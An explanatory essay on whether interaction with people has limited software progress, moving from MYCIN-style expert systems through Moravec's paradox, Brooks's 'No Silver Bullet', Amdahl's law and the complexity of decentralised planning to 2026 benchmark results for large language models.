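# Is software progress held back by interaction? From expert systems to socially competent machines

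## What the question asks and the terms it needs

By the mid-1970s, programmers had built software that could do part of a specialist's work in one narrow field. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes DENDRAL, a family of programs from Stanford University that helped chemists work out the structure of unknown molecules, and its offshoot MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. Many similar programs followed over the next few decades, and some matched specialists on the tasks their makers chose. But they did not grow into general intelligence, and few became easy to deal with.

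One explanation is that interaction has held software back. On this view, finding out what people wanted, sharing context with them and working alongside them were always harder than the expert part of a job, and progress in software had to wait until machines could do these things.

The view that interaction holds back software progress is appealing because a program can diagnose well from a doctor's notes and still fail a patient who uses it directly. Suppose a program reads a doctor's written summary of a case and names the right illness as often as a specialist would. The doctor has already done some of the work by picking out the symptoms that matter, dropping the rest and settling on the question. When the patient uses the same program herself, she mentions her headache but not her stiff neck, because she doesn't know that the neck matters. She is then reassured by an answer that a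 doctor would read as a warning. The program has failed her, though it has the same medical knowledge as before. Experimenters have found gaps of this kind with real users.

### One misunderstanding, and the words for it

Maya texts her flatmate Ben to ask if he could book them a table for Friday at the Italian place. Ben books a table for two at the restaurant round the corner. Maya meant the one across town, and she wanted a table for four because her parents are visiting.

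Her message was an *underspecified request*, meaning that it left out something Ben needed to carry it out correctly. Most requests leave things out, usually without harm. "The Italian place" would have been enough if they had only ever gone to one.

Maya lacked *common ground*, which is what the parties to an exchange know and also know each other to know. If Ben had heard about the visit from Maya's mother, both flatmates would have known about it, but it would not have been common ground. Maya, unaware that Ben knew, could not have relied on it when she wrote her message. *Grounding* is the work of building common ground. Ben could have done it in ten seconds by texting back "The one on the corner, just us two?"

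He might also have understood her without asking. If he remembered that Maya disliked the food round the corner, he could have concluded that she meant somewhere else. This would have taken *theory of mind*, which is working out what others believe, want and intend, and predicting their actions from it. Maya could have used it too, by noticing that Ben had no way of knowing about her parents.

An *interaction problem* is a failure that arises between a system and the people it deals with, even though the system could do the task if someone specified it fully. Suppose Ben books a table correctly when he gets the full instruction (four people, half past seven, the restaurant across town) but fails when he gets only part of it. That failure is an interaction problem. If he also failed with the full instruction, he would lack the skill to book a table. Interaction problems are caused by a lack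 of *interactive competence*, which covers finding out what a partner wants, sharing context, repairing misunderstandings and coordinating action.

An *expert system* solves problems in one specialty by applying rules that its makers took from human experts. MYCIN's builders set three conditions for the name: the program had to solve complex problems at an expert's level, reason in a way people could understand, and accept new knowledge easily. An expert system has two main parts, a knowledge base of facts and rules, mostly of the form "if A and B, then C", and an inference engine that chains the rules together. MYCIN mainly chained them backward. It started from the conclusion it had to establish, looked for rules that would yield it, and then looked for the facts those rules depended on. When a fact was missing, it prompted the user for it.

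An expert system for restaurant bookings would therefore do better than Ben in one respect, because it always asks for the size of the party if a rule depends on it. But it asks only about what its rules cover. If its makers never wrote a rule for telling two Italian restaurants apart, it will not ask which one to book, however puzzled Maya is by the result.

A *large language model* (LLM), by contrast, is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer and act. It has no fixed list of facts to collect. Given Maya's message, it may ask which restaurant she means or guess, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will make the better choice.

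An *agent* is an LLM that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It would book a restaurant rather than suggest one, so misreading the request has worse consequences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulated runs of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. An agent that misread a request could spend that long on the wrong task.

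### Four claims

People who say that interaction holds software back may mean any of four things:

1. Adding expertise to narrow systems does not produce generality.
2. How well people can use capable software limits its value.
3. Interactive competence is harder to build than expert task performance.
4. Communication between people and machines limits the making of software, AI included.

The claim that expertise does not add up to generality needs a definition of generality. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests for AI, defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Systems that gained thousands of rules and improved in their own field, but became no quicker at learning another, would support the claim. A system that absorbed many specialties and then learned an unfamiliar one with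 little help would count against it. The claim's truth doesn't depend on whether anyone uses the programs, so it takes a further argument to conclude that interaction was what was missing.

The best test of the claim about use keeps the software fixed. If a program scores well alone, people working with it score worse, and the gap narrows when designers change only the interface or the users' training, then use limits the program's value. If value instead rises in step with the program's own ability while people use it as before, that counts against the claim. Disuse alone is weak evidence, since a capable program may sit idle because it costs too much, the law forbids it, nobody trusts it, or nobody had the problem it solves.

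The claim about difficulty compares two things that have no common scale, so anyone who makes it should say whether "harder" means more years, more money, or more data to reach the level of a competent adult. It would be good evidence for the claim if several generations of models passed expert examinations but kept failing at exchanges that most adults manage, even though developers put comparable effort into both. If scores on interactive tests rose as fast as scores on expert tests, that would be evidence against it.

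The condition about effort is the awkward one. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) attributes the speed of progress in mathematics partly to answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. Nobody has an answer key for Maya's text message. A sceptic can therefore say that interactive competence lags because it is hard to grade, not because it is hard in any deeper sense. The difference may not matter to a developer this year, but it matters a good deal for a forecast, since an easy and reliable way of grading conversations could close the lag quickly.

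The claim about making software concerns a different conversation, in which experts explain what they know to engineers, or to the program itself, before users talk to the finished program. MYCIN's builders described a division of labour in which engineers help experts build a system that other people later consult, and their 1973 grant application already proposed letting doctors teach MYCIN its rules directly. The claim would gain support if teams wrote code many times faster but still delivered at nearly the old pace because they spent their hours learning what customers wanted and checking the result. It would be undermined if delivery sped up along with coding, or if the delays turned out to have another cause. With AI, limited computing power is an obvious possibility.

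### What makes something a bottleneck

Two of the claims, the one about use and the one about making software, say that interaction is a *bottleneck*: the part of a process whose speed or quality limits the whole, so that improving other parts gains little. The idea is easiest to see in hours. Suppose a job takes ten hours. Three of them go on agreeing what the customer wants and checking the result, and seven on the work in between. Let a machine speed up only the seven:

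| Speed of the work in between | Total hours | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 6.5 | 1.54 |
| Ten times as fast | 3.7 | 2.70 |
| A hundred times as fast | 3.07 | 3.26 |
| Instant | 3 | 3.33 |

No machine, however fast, can make the whole job more than about 3.3 times faster. The general rule, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, is that if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.7, so as *s* grows without limit, the overall speedup approaches 1/0.3.

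The same example shows that a bottleneck can move. At the start, halving the three hours of talk and checking cuts the job from 10 hours to 8.5, a speed-up of only 1.18, so money would be better spent on speeding up the other seven hours. Once the work in between runs ten times faster, halving the talk and checking cuts the job from 3.7 hours to 2.2, a speed-up of 1.68. Interaction could therefore have been a minor limit on progress in 1985 and the main one in 2026 without becoming any harder.

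All this assumes that agreeing and checking still take three hours, which may not be true. A machine that produces more work leaves more to check, so if agreeing and checking grew to five hours, the ceiling would drop to a factor of two. But quick drafts may also help customers discover what they want, which would reduce those hours and raise the ceiling.

How difficult a part of a task is doesn't determine whether it is a bottleneck. If Ben wants to ask Maya how many people are coming and she is in a meeting until six, the booking has to wait, even though the question is easy. Telling from Maya's voice that she is tired may be very hard for a machine, but failing to do so doesn't delay the booking. So interactive competence could be harder to build than expertise and yet hold up very little of the work people want from software, or it could be easier to build and hold up much of that work.

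### Expert tasks in late 2026

On tests with clear answers, the best models have surpassed most specialists. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, solved six of the tier's 48 problems (13%) in one run. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026), and OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. In September, 量子位 (QbitAI)'s *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that Astra had solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch now considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The same month, Astra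 scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the standard software that ARC Prize wraps around every model, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

The mathematics results call for some caution because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. That access cannot fully explain GPT-5 Pro's results, since five of the eight problems it solved at least once came from the 20 that Epoch AI held back. Many problems also remain unsolved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gave five models 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four models solved none.

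In October, OpenAI published a larger set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on open problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so there was hardly any conversation. An open problem in mathematics usually reaches the model with its terms already defined, which makes it a very different kind of request from Maya's text message.

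ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because the player receives no instructions and has to discover the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026) reports that humans solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The scoring penalizes trial and error. For each level, it divides the human's number of actions by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person took ten scores 1%. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it can evidently discover an unstated goal. But high scores on this test are only weak evidence of grounding, even though they are evidence of exploration, because the designer fixes the goal of a game in advance and the game has no beliefs about the player and cannot lose patience.

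The same test also provides evidence about generality. The Decoder describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, using software written by hand for one environment, scored 97.1% there and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The hand-built expertise did not carry over, much as the claim about narrow systems would predict. Astra achieved its later scores without such game-specific help, so the claim fits hand-built expertise better than it fits whatever models now learn in training.

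LLMs also differ from expert systems in breadth. An expert system was narrow by design, and MYCIN covered only infectious disease. In a November 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at or near the top in physics reasoning, factual knowledge, building interactive 3D scenes and planning for robots. The models gained this breadth through training on text from all of those fields, not through engineers interviewing experts in each one and typing in their rules.

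The older programs were both narrow and awkward to use, so when a doctor gave up on one, it was hard to tell whether its knowledge base was too small or it was too tiresome to consult. A current LLM covers nearly every subject to some degree and takes requests in ordinary language. If people using it still get the wrong answer to a question it can answer when someone else writes the question out in full, a narrow knowledge base is no longer the likely cause.

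## Arguments that dealing with people is harder than expert work

Most arguments for this view are older than LLMs. The people who made them were thinking of apes, robots, payroll programs and rule-based AI. An argument that was sound in 1986 may not apply to a system that has learned from a large share of everything people have written.

### Crusoe and Friday

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) started from the puzzle that apes seem cleverer than they need to be. They reason impressively in laboratories, but the wild gorillas Humphrey watched for two months in the Virunga mountains did little except eat, sleep and play, since food was plentiful and predators were few. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, which looks inventive, but a researcher who tried it found no way to work out beforehand which probe to use or how to move it. He learned by trial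 and error and by copying an experienced chimpanzee. Evolution doesn't usually preserve an ability that takes a lot of resources to maintain if animals never use it, so Humphrey asked what the apes' reasoning was for.

Humphrey argued that apes need their intelligence to deal with other apes. Living in a group lets the young learn from their elders, but group members also compete for food and mates while depending on one another. An ape that wants to change another's behaviour has to predict the response, then its own best reply, and so on, as a chess player does. Its knowledge of a rival also goes out of date as the rival changes tactics, often in response to what the ape just did, whereas its knowledge of termite mounds stays good for years. Humphrey's example was Robinson Crusoe, who faced many practical problems on his island but, on this reading, only had to think hard once Man Friday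 arrived.

Humphrey also proposed a mechanism that would drive intelligence upward. An ape's rivals belong to its own breeding population, so any inherited gain in outwitting them spreads, and the next generation has to be cleverer to do equally well. He guessed that this increase stops when settling social disputes takes more time than the animals can spare.

He admitted that he had little evidence. If he was right, species with more complex societies should have more intelligent members, but wolves seemed to live in complex societies without being especially intelligent, and orang-utans seemed intelligent despite their simpler social lives. There were also no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence. He called for a laboratory test in which a subject could reach its goal only by adapting to a partner that kept changing in response, and he suggested that a computer could play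 the partner. Researchers now run similar tests with a machine as the subject.

Even if Humphrey was right about apes, it doesn't follow that social skill is harder to program than expert thought. He thought that the intelligence apes and early humans developed for dealing with one another later produced philosophy and science. If so, a machine with expert thought might be expected to have social skill as well. But MYCIN had none, and neither have chess programs. They reached a high standard through rules and search, a route no animal took. Social skill may well be a separate problem for machines, then, though not necessarily a harder one.

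Humphrey's description of the task holds up better than the history. An alarming question from any kind of system may change how a patient answers the next one, whereas a molecule's structure stays the same whatever DENDRAL guesses. An LLM has learned from a vast number of exchanges, but these were between other people, so they are a good guide to how patients in general respond and a poorer guide to how a particular patient will respond to a particular machine. Developers can partly make up for this by letting models practise with real or simulated partners.

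Humphrey also expected people to apply social habits to things that cannot respond to them. His example was the gambler who keeps betting on red as though the wheel must eventually give in. A user with the same habit will talk to a program as she would to a friend and leave out whatever a friend would already know. Part of any interaction problem may therefore come from the user's own habits.

### Old skills and new ones

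*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how roboticists were shocked in the early 1970s when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected reasoning programs to cameras and mechanical arms. Programs that only reasoned were doing their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but the best of the robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and many failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, had two chess machines among the top hundred players in the world, as long as someone typed in the moves. The university's only robot for moving the pieces was complicated and unreliable.

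Moravec had already argued in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that what people find hard is often easy for machines, and the reverse. This is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are bad at it. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

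Moravec's main examples all concern the physical world. Extending his paradox to dealing with people requires showing that social skills are also old, unconscious and refined by selection. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that a skill must be old and that selection must also have rewarded improvement in it all along, but an animal gains little from communicating well among others that communicate badly. Human language is also recent, and people have produced a great deal of text from which machines can learn. That would explain why engineers built fluent chatbots before capable household robots.

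Humphrey's ratchet supports the opposite view, since an ape can benefit from predicting its rivals even if none of them can speak. Both arguments may be right, but about different skills. Machines would then learn language fairly easily and have more trouble working out what a speaker believes or intends. Tests of theory of mind offer evidence on whether they have that trouble.

Erdil also argues that evolution can have built only a limited amount into the brain. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to record at one byte each, while the genome holds about 400 megabytes by his count. Evolution can therefore have fixed only the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. A machine without those instincts may be able to compensate with more data than anyone meets in a lifetime. On this basis Erdil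 expected machines to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering before plumbing and surgery, and this year's mathematics results fit his forecast. Social skill could also divide by how much data exists, since public writing is abundant but records of what two acquaintances each knew, saw and meant over several years are scarce.

Narayanan, a computer scientist, goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* and argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. AI researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as telling how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as deciphering lost scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will show the paradox whether or not it is true. His objection applies equally to claims about dealing with people. Customers tell a cash machine how much money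 they want and receive the right amount, but nobody counts this as success at interaction. Predicting share prices is expert work that machines and most experts fail at. A fair comparison would need a sample of social and expert tasks chosen before anyone knew the results.

The list of supposedly hard skills has also changed over time. Computer vision was a standard example until about 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognising objects. Narayanan points out that people then stopped citing it. Notes to a later Epoch AI podcast with Erdil give agency and common sense as further examples. If a skill is dropped from the list as soon as machines acquire it, the paradox can never be wrong, and it can't help forecasters.

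Computer vision also shows how learning avoids the difficulty Moravec described. Skills that people exercise unconsciously are hard to program because nobody can write down how they work. A network trained on labelled pictures can learn without such a description if it has enough examples and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. For systems that learn from human talk, the evolutionary arguments have become mostly arguments about data, specifically which exchanges are recorded and who can judge whether they went well.

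### The background to a request

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that AI researchers would not reach human understanding by adding more rules. Every rule holds only in some circumstances. People usually see at once whether a rule applies, but a program needs another rule to decide, and that rule has its own exceptions. Suppose a booking program reserves a seat for each person a customer mentions, and one customer writes that there will be four of them if her parents' train is on time. Her flatmate would book for four and warn the restaurant. The program needs a rule about late trains, then one about strikes, then one about parents who often cancel. Dreyfus thought that in people this regress ends in bodily skill and the practices they grew up with, rather than in a final rule.

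Terry Winograd, an AI researcher, came to a similar view. Around 1970 he had written SHRDLU, a program that discussed toy blocks in ordinary English and moved them about in a simulated world. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that such a program works only because its maker has settled in advance what everything in its world can mean. In their best-known example, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true, and it would help a person worried about damp, but the questioner is presumably thirsty, and the words "water" and "refrigerator" don't show which of these purposes the person has.

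Other researchers hoped to write the background down. Moravec mentions Cyc, a ten-year project in Texas whose staff expected to produce more than a hundred million logical sentences about everyday objects and actions. He also saw a difficulty with this approach. Each new fact can combine with all the others, so a program soon has too many possibilities to search.

LLMs are the best reply to Dreyfus. It's hard to imagine a current one giving the eggplant answer, though nobody wrote it a rule about thirst. The regress is a good argument against listing background knowledge, but not against a system that learns it from examples. In his introduction to a new edition in 1992, Dreyfus granted that neural networks need no explicit list, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs, desires and bodies. The breadth of today's models counts against a strong form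 of that doubt. They can evidently learn a good deal about what people find relevant from text, without ever having been thirsty.

Every adult in their city knows what restaurants are for, but only Maya and Ben know that she dislikes the food round the corner and that her parents are visiting, so no training data includes these facts. A machine has to get them from her messages or calendar, remember them from last time, or ask. A new human assistant has the same problem on her first morning, so the difficulty is more one of access than of understanding, but it can ruin a booking just as badly. Winograd and Flores argued that people discover what they have taken for granted when something goes wrong. Their advice that designers should plan for breakdowns and give users a way out of them still applies here.

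### Deciding what to build

People who make software face difficulties before anyone can use it. In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Brooks (1986) divided their work into two parts. The *essence* is working out the interlocking concepts that make up a program, and the *accidents* are the labour of expressing those concepts in code and fitting them to a machine. Brooks argued that the great advances up to then had removed accidents. High-level programming languages, for instance, had made programmers at least five times as productive. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within the next ten years.

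Brooks's reasoning follows the arithmetic of Amdahl's law. Eliminating all accidental work would make the whole job ten times faster only if that work took up nine tenths of all effort, and Brooks didn't believe that programmers still spent close to that much of their effort on it.

People add to the essential difficulty of software in two ways. First, a programmer has to fit her work to institutions and systems that various people designed for their own reasons, and redesigning her program won't make them simpler. A physicist, by contrast, can hope that nature follows a few simple laws. Second, the programmer has to find out what the client wants. Brooks considered "deciding precisely what to build" the hardest single part of the job and the hardest to fix later. He wrote that clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer, and he thought it impossible for them to specify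 a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

However, Brooks did not think all essential work was of this kind. Programs are also complex because hardly any two parts are alike, the number of possible states is enormous, and nobody can draw a picture that captures the whole. A programmer writing only for herself would face the same difficulties. Brooks therefore supports the claim that communication limits software development, but only for part of the work, and he does not measure how large that part is.

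The boundary Brooks drew has since become less secure. He expected little from AI because the AI he knew would only have made programs easier to express. Speech recognition, for example, helps a programmer say something but not decide what to say. An LLM can propose a design or point out that two of the client's demands conflict, and both tasks belong to what Brooks called essence. Faster coding also helps with requirements indirectly. One of Brooks's own remedies was the rapid prototype, a rough working version that lets clients find out what they dislike. If each version takes an hour instead of a month, clients can try and reject many more of them. Finished programs may not be reaching users much sooner, however, since releases lag well behind code in workplace records.

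Software has also spread even though nobody has solved the requirements problem. Brooks recalls that in 1960 the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer would pay another $250,000 for a payroll program built around his firm's own procedures. By the 1980s an office machine cost $50,000, and its buyers could not afford custom programs. Firms instead changed their payroll procedures to suit the packages on sale, even though the packages had hardly improved.

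### Brittle software and faster hardware

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual-reality pioneer Lanier (2000) criticized the same kind of adjustment by people to software. Americans, he observed, borrow money they don't need to improve the credit ratings that crude programs calculate for them. He argued that the programs then seem clever because people have made themselves stupid to suit them. User satisfaction can therefore be a misleading measure of how well software deals with people, since satisfied users may have learned to ask only for what the program can do.

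Lanier's larger complaint was that software failed to improve while hardware doubled in speed roughly every eighteen months. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop, though much faster and with more storage, took all night. One cause was that, for many methods, doubling the amount of data more than doubles the work. At Lanier's rate, hardware becomes about a hundred times faster in a decade, but if the files also grow a hundredfold and the work rises with the square of their size, the job takes a hundred times longer than before. Disk capacity had also grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried the data. Lanier also considered software *brittle*, meaning that it broke before it would bend. Programmers in a hurry built on old code written in other settings, and the pieces conflicted in ways that were hard to trace.

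In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001), an inventor who had worked on speech recognition for decades, replied that complex software need not be brittle. He said programs were already landing aircraft and monitoring patients in critical care with very few failures. He argued that computers felt slow because users kept demanding more of them, and suggested that anyone who missed the old ones try using one again. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed three hours of training and couldn't follow continuous speech. By 2001, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary that needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech.

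Kurzweil's figures support the pessimists more than his tone suggests. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, and processor performance for a given price about every year. Over ten years, software would improve by a factor of roughly 3.2 and hardware by a factor of roughly 1,000, which is the gap that bothered Lanier. A tenfold gain in software productivity would take about twenty years, which is consistent with Brooks's prediction.

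Kurzweil was more convincing about the remedy. He expected machines to overcome brittleness through self-organising methods, such as neural networks, rather than through more explicit logic. LLMs came to cope with misspelt and unfinished sentences in roughly this way, although engineers achieved this by training them on text, and he had expected the decisive ideas to come from reverse-engineering the brain. But none of his examples shows software finding out what somebody wants. The goal of an automatic landing is fixed before the aircraft takes off, and his speech recogniser transcribed words without having to work out why anyone had said them. The code clashes Lanier described are also mostly between programs, not between programs and people. Both men could therefore be right about reliability without settling whether dealing with people is harder than expert work.

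### Whether the market wanted generality

Unlike these writers, Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital contracts, doesn't think software's lack of generality means that something held it back. Machines took over arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each improved rapidly for a time. Modern economies owe their wealth to extreme specialisation, and Szabo argues that specialised machines would soundly beat a general intelligence in the marketplace, even if one were possible. If he is right, expert systems may have stayed narrow only because customers wanted narrow tools.

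His argument shows that we can't conclude something essential was missing from a system just because it never became general, and the example of expert systems alone is not enough to restore that inference. But he leaves out the work involved in using many specialists. Somebody has to decide which one to call, put the request in its terms and combine the answers. Maya's dinner involves a calendar, a map, four people's tastes and a late train. A generalist that comes second to a specialist at each of those could still be the better choice, because she has to explain herself only once. The cost of training one large model can also be spread over thousands of uses.

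Broad models have since become popular, which counts against Szabo's forecast, though not decisively. The ranking that shows their breadth compares general models only with one another, not with specialist machines. An agent that passes a long calculation to ordinary code also reproduces his division of labour within a single product.

Szabo accepts that communication limits software development. He thinks that information passes far less easily between people and computers than between people, and that programmers therefore spend most of their time on user interfaces and preparing data. But he rejects the idea that a shortage of general programs is evidence of a bottleneck.

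### Cooperation as a mathematical problem

Mathematicians have asked how much harder planning becomes when two agents must act together but know different things. This version of the question doesn't depend on primates or markets.

The simplest case is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent observes the current state before every choice and tries to maximize its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*. It can plan backward by finding the best final action for each state, using those results to find the best action one step earlier, and so on. This is manageable because the agent can ignore its past once it knows the current state.

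In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent gets only a clue after each action, an observation *o* that is more likely in some states than in others. Suppose that Ben is choosing a restaurant alone and has heard a rumour that one of them has closed. He can sum up everything he has heard as a *belief*, a probability *b*(*s*) for each state, and revise it after every clue:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

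The sum shows where the last action probably led, and *O* is the chance of getting this clue there. Planning is harder because there are far more possible beliefs than states, but Ben still needs only his current belief and the number of steps left.

The *decentralised* form has two or more agents. Each chooses its own actions and receives its own clues, but their combined actions determine what happens and they all share one reward. They may agree on a plan beforehand, but then each acts only on what it has observed itself. In the restaurant example, Ben and Maya now have to turn up at the same restaurant after hearing different rumours, and they can't contact each other.

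Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis settled the difficulty of both single-agent problems in 1987, and Bernstein and colleagues that of the decentralised one in 2002. Their results hold for finite horizons no longer than the number of states:

| Problem | What each decision rests on | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | The exact state | P-complete |
| Partially observable | One belief, built from all the clues so far | PSPACE-complete |
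| Decentralised, two or more agents | Each agent's own clues | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only as some power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains the problems it can solve with an amount of memory that grows only that fast, though the number of steps may grow faster. NEXP is larger again, and for its hardest problems even checking a proposed solution can take exponentially many steps. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this, but there is a proof that NEXP-complete problems can't be.

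The jump in difficulty comes from Ben and Maya no longer sharing a belief about which restaurant is open. Whether Ben should go to the corner restaurant depends on where Maya will go, which depends on what she has heard, and she faces the same uncertainty about him. He therefore needs beliefs about her evidence and her plan as well as about which restaurant is open.

Even the smallest example has many possible plans. Suppose each agent has two possible actions and can receive either of two observations after each step. A three-step plan must specify a first action, a second action for each of the two possible observations, and a third for each of the four possible sequences of observations. That makes seven choices between two actions, or 2⁷ = 128 plans. Four steps need fifteen choices, or 2¹⁵ = 32,768 plans. Two agents have 128 × 128 = 16,384 joint plans over three steps, and about 1.07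 billion over four.

A problem with more possible plans can still be easier to solve. Suppose one planner receives both agents' observations and picks both their actions. She has four combined actions and four combined observations, so a three-step plan contains 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 choices, and there are 4²¹, or about 4.4 trillion, possible plans. The separated agents have only 16,384, but her problem is easier because she can work backward and settle each choice separately, which takes only 21 × 4 = 84 evaluations. The separated agents can't do this, because the best reply to any one clue depends on the partner's whole plan.

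Bernstein and colleagues' result holds even when the two agents' combined observations would reveal the exact state. In that case, sharing observations instantly and without penalty before every step would reduce the hardest of the three problems to the easiest. This is a strong formal argument for establishing common ground.

The theorems concern methods that must find the best plan in every case, including the most contrived, so they don't show that ordinary cooperation is nearly impossible. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways engineers routinely get around such results. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is very hard in general, but programs have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly and come within 0.0474% of the best tour for one with 1,904,711. Engineers also write methods for the cases they actually meet, or change the problem, as warehouse owners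 do when they mark the floor so that robots can locate themselves. People cooperate in much the same ways when they settle for a decent dinner, follow conventions such as meeting at the usual place, or send a text when in doubt.

The theorems also apply to people as much as to machines. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making this point about a related question in complexity theory. A limit on all computation cannot show how humans and machines differ. Flatmates arrange to meet for dinner without solving NEXP-complete problems, so the theorems cannot explain why a program should do worse at it than they do.

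The decentralised problem also assumes that both agents know the reward. Ben didn't know it when Maya asked him for a table at the Italian place. He could have phoned and asked her anything, but he thought he already knew what she wanted.

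## How expert systems grew without becoming general

Ben booked the wrong table because he had to guess what Maya wanted. An expert system doesn't need to make such guesses because its designers decide beforehand which problem it will work on, what it may ask and which answers it can give. Within those limits, fairly simple programs could match specialists. Over the following decade, engineers added thousands more rules to such programs. The programs then covered more cases in their own fields but came no closer to working in a second one.

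### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, Stanford's program for choosing antibiotics, stored each fact as a *triple* of an object, an attribute and a value, such as (organism 1, shape, rod). Its rules derived new triples from existing ones. A typical rule, somewhat simplified, was that if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and comes from a patient with weakened defences, it may be *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that mostly infects people who are already ill.

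Suppose a doctor consults MYCIN about a blood infection. The program's goal is a triple with a missing value, the identity of organism 1, and an index lists the rules that could supply it. MYCIN tries the *Pseudomonas* rule and checks its conditions in turn. No rule can infer the organism's stain or shape, so MYCIN prompts the doctor for both. Another rule can infer weakened defences from a low white cell count, so MYCIN makes the state of the patient's defences a new goal and prompts the doctor for the count. When the doctor enters a low count, MYCIN infers that the defences are weakened and then uses the *Pseudomonas* rule to record *Pseudomonas* as a possibility. It then tries the remaining rules about identity, because it follows every relevant path before settling on an answer.

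*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book by MYCIN's builders, describes two additions that kept the questions sensible. MYCIN checked a rule's conditions in advance and skipped the rule if one was already known to be false. A few rules also worked forward from the data. When a doctor entered that a patient was male, MYCIN immediately recorded that he was not pregnant, so it did not ask questions for rules that required a pregnancy.

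Medical rules rarely hold for certain, so each one carries a *certainty factor*, a number that reaches 1 when the conclusion is definite. The builders in effect asked their experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that the rule's conditions held. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis *h*, the factor is roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence *e* removes:

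CF ≈ (*P*(*h* | *e*) − *P*(*h*)) / (1 − *P*(*h*))

*P*(*h*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and *P*(*h* | *e*) is the probability after it. If a doctor's estimate rises from 20% to 60%, the remaining doubt falls by half, from 80% to 40%, which gives a factor of 0.5.

Suppose the *Pseudomonas* rule has a factor of 0.6, and a second rule, for patients with serious burns, supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. If both rules' conditions certainly hold, MYCIN combines the two favourable factors *x* and *y* as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), which gives the same result in either order. Here the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, because the first rule leaves a doubt of 0.4 and the second removes half of it.

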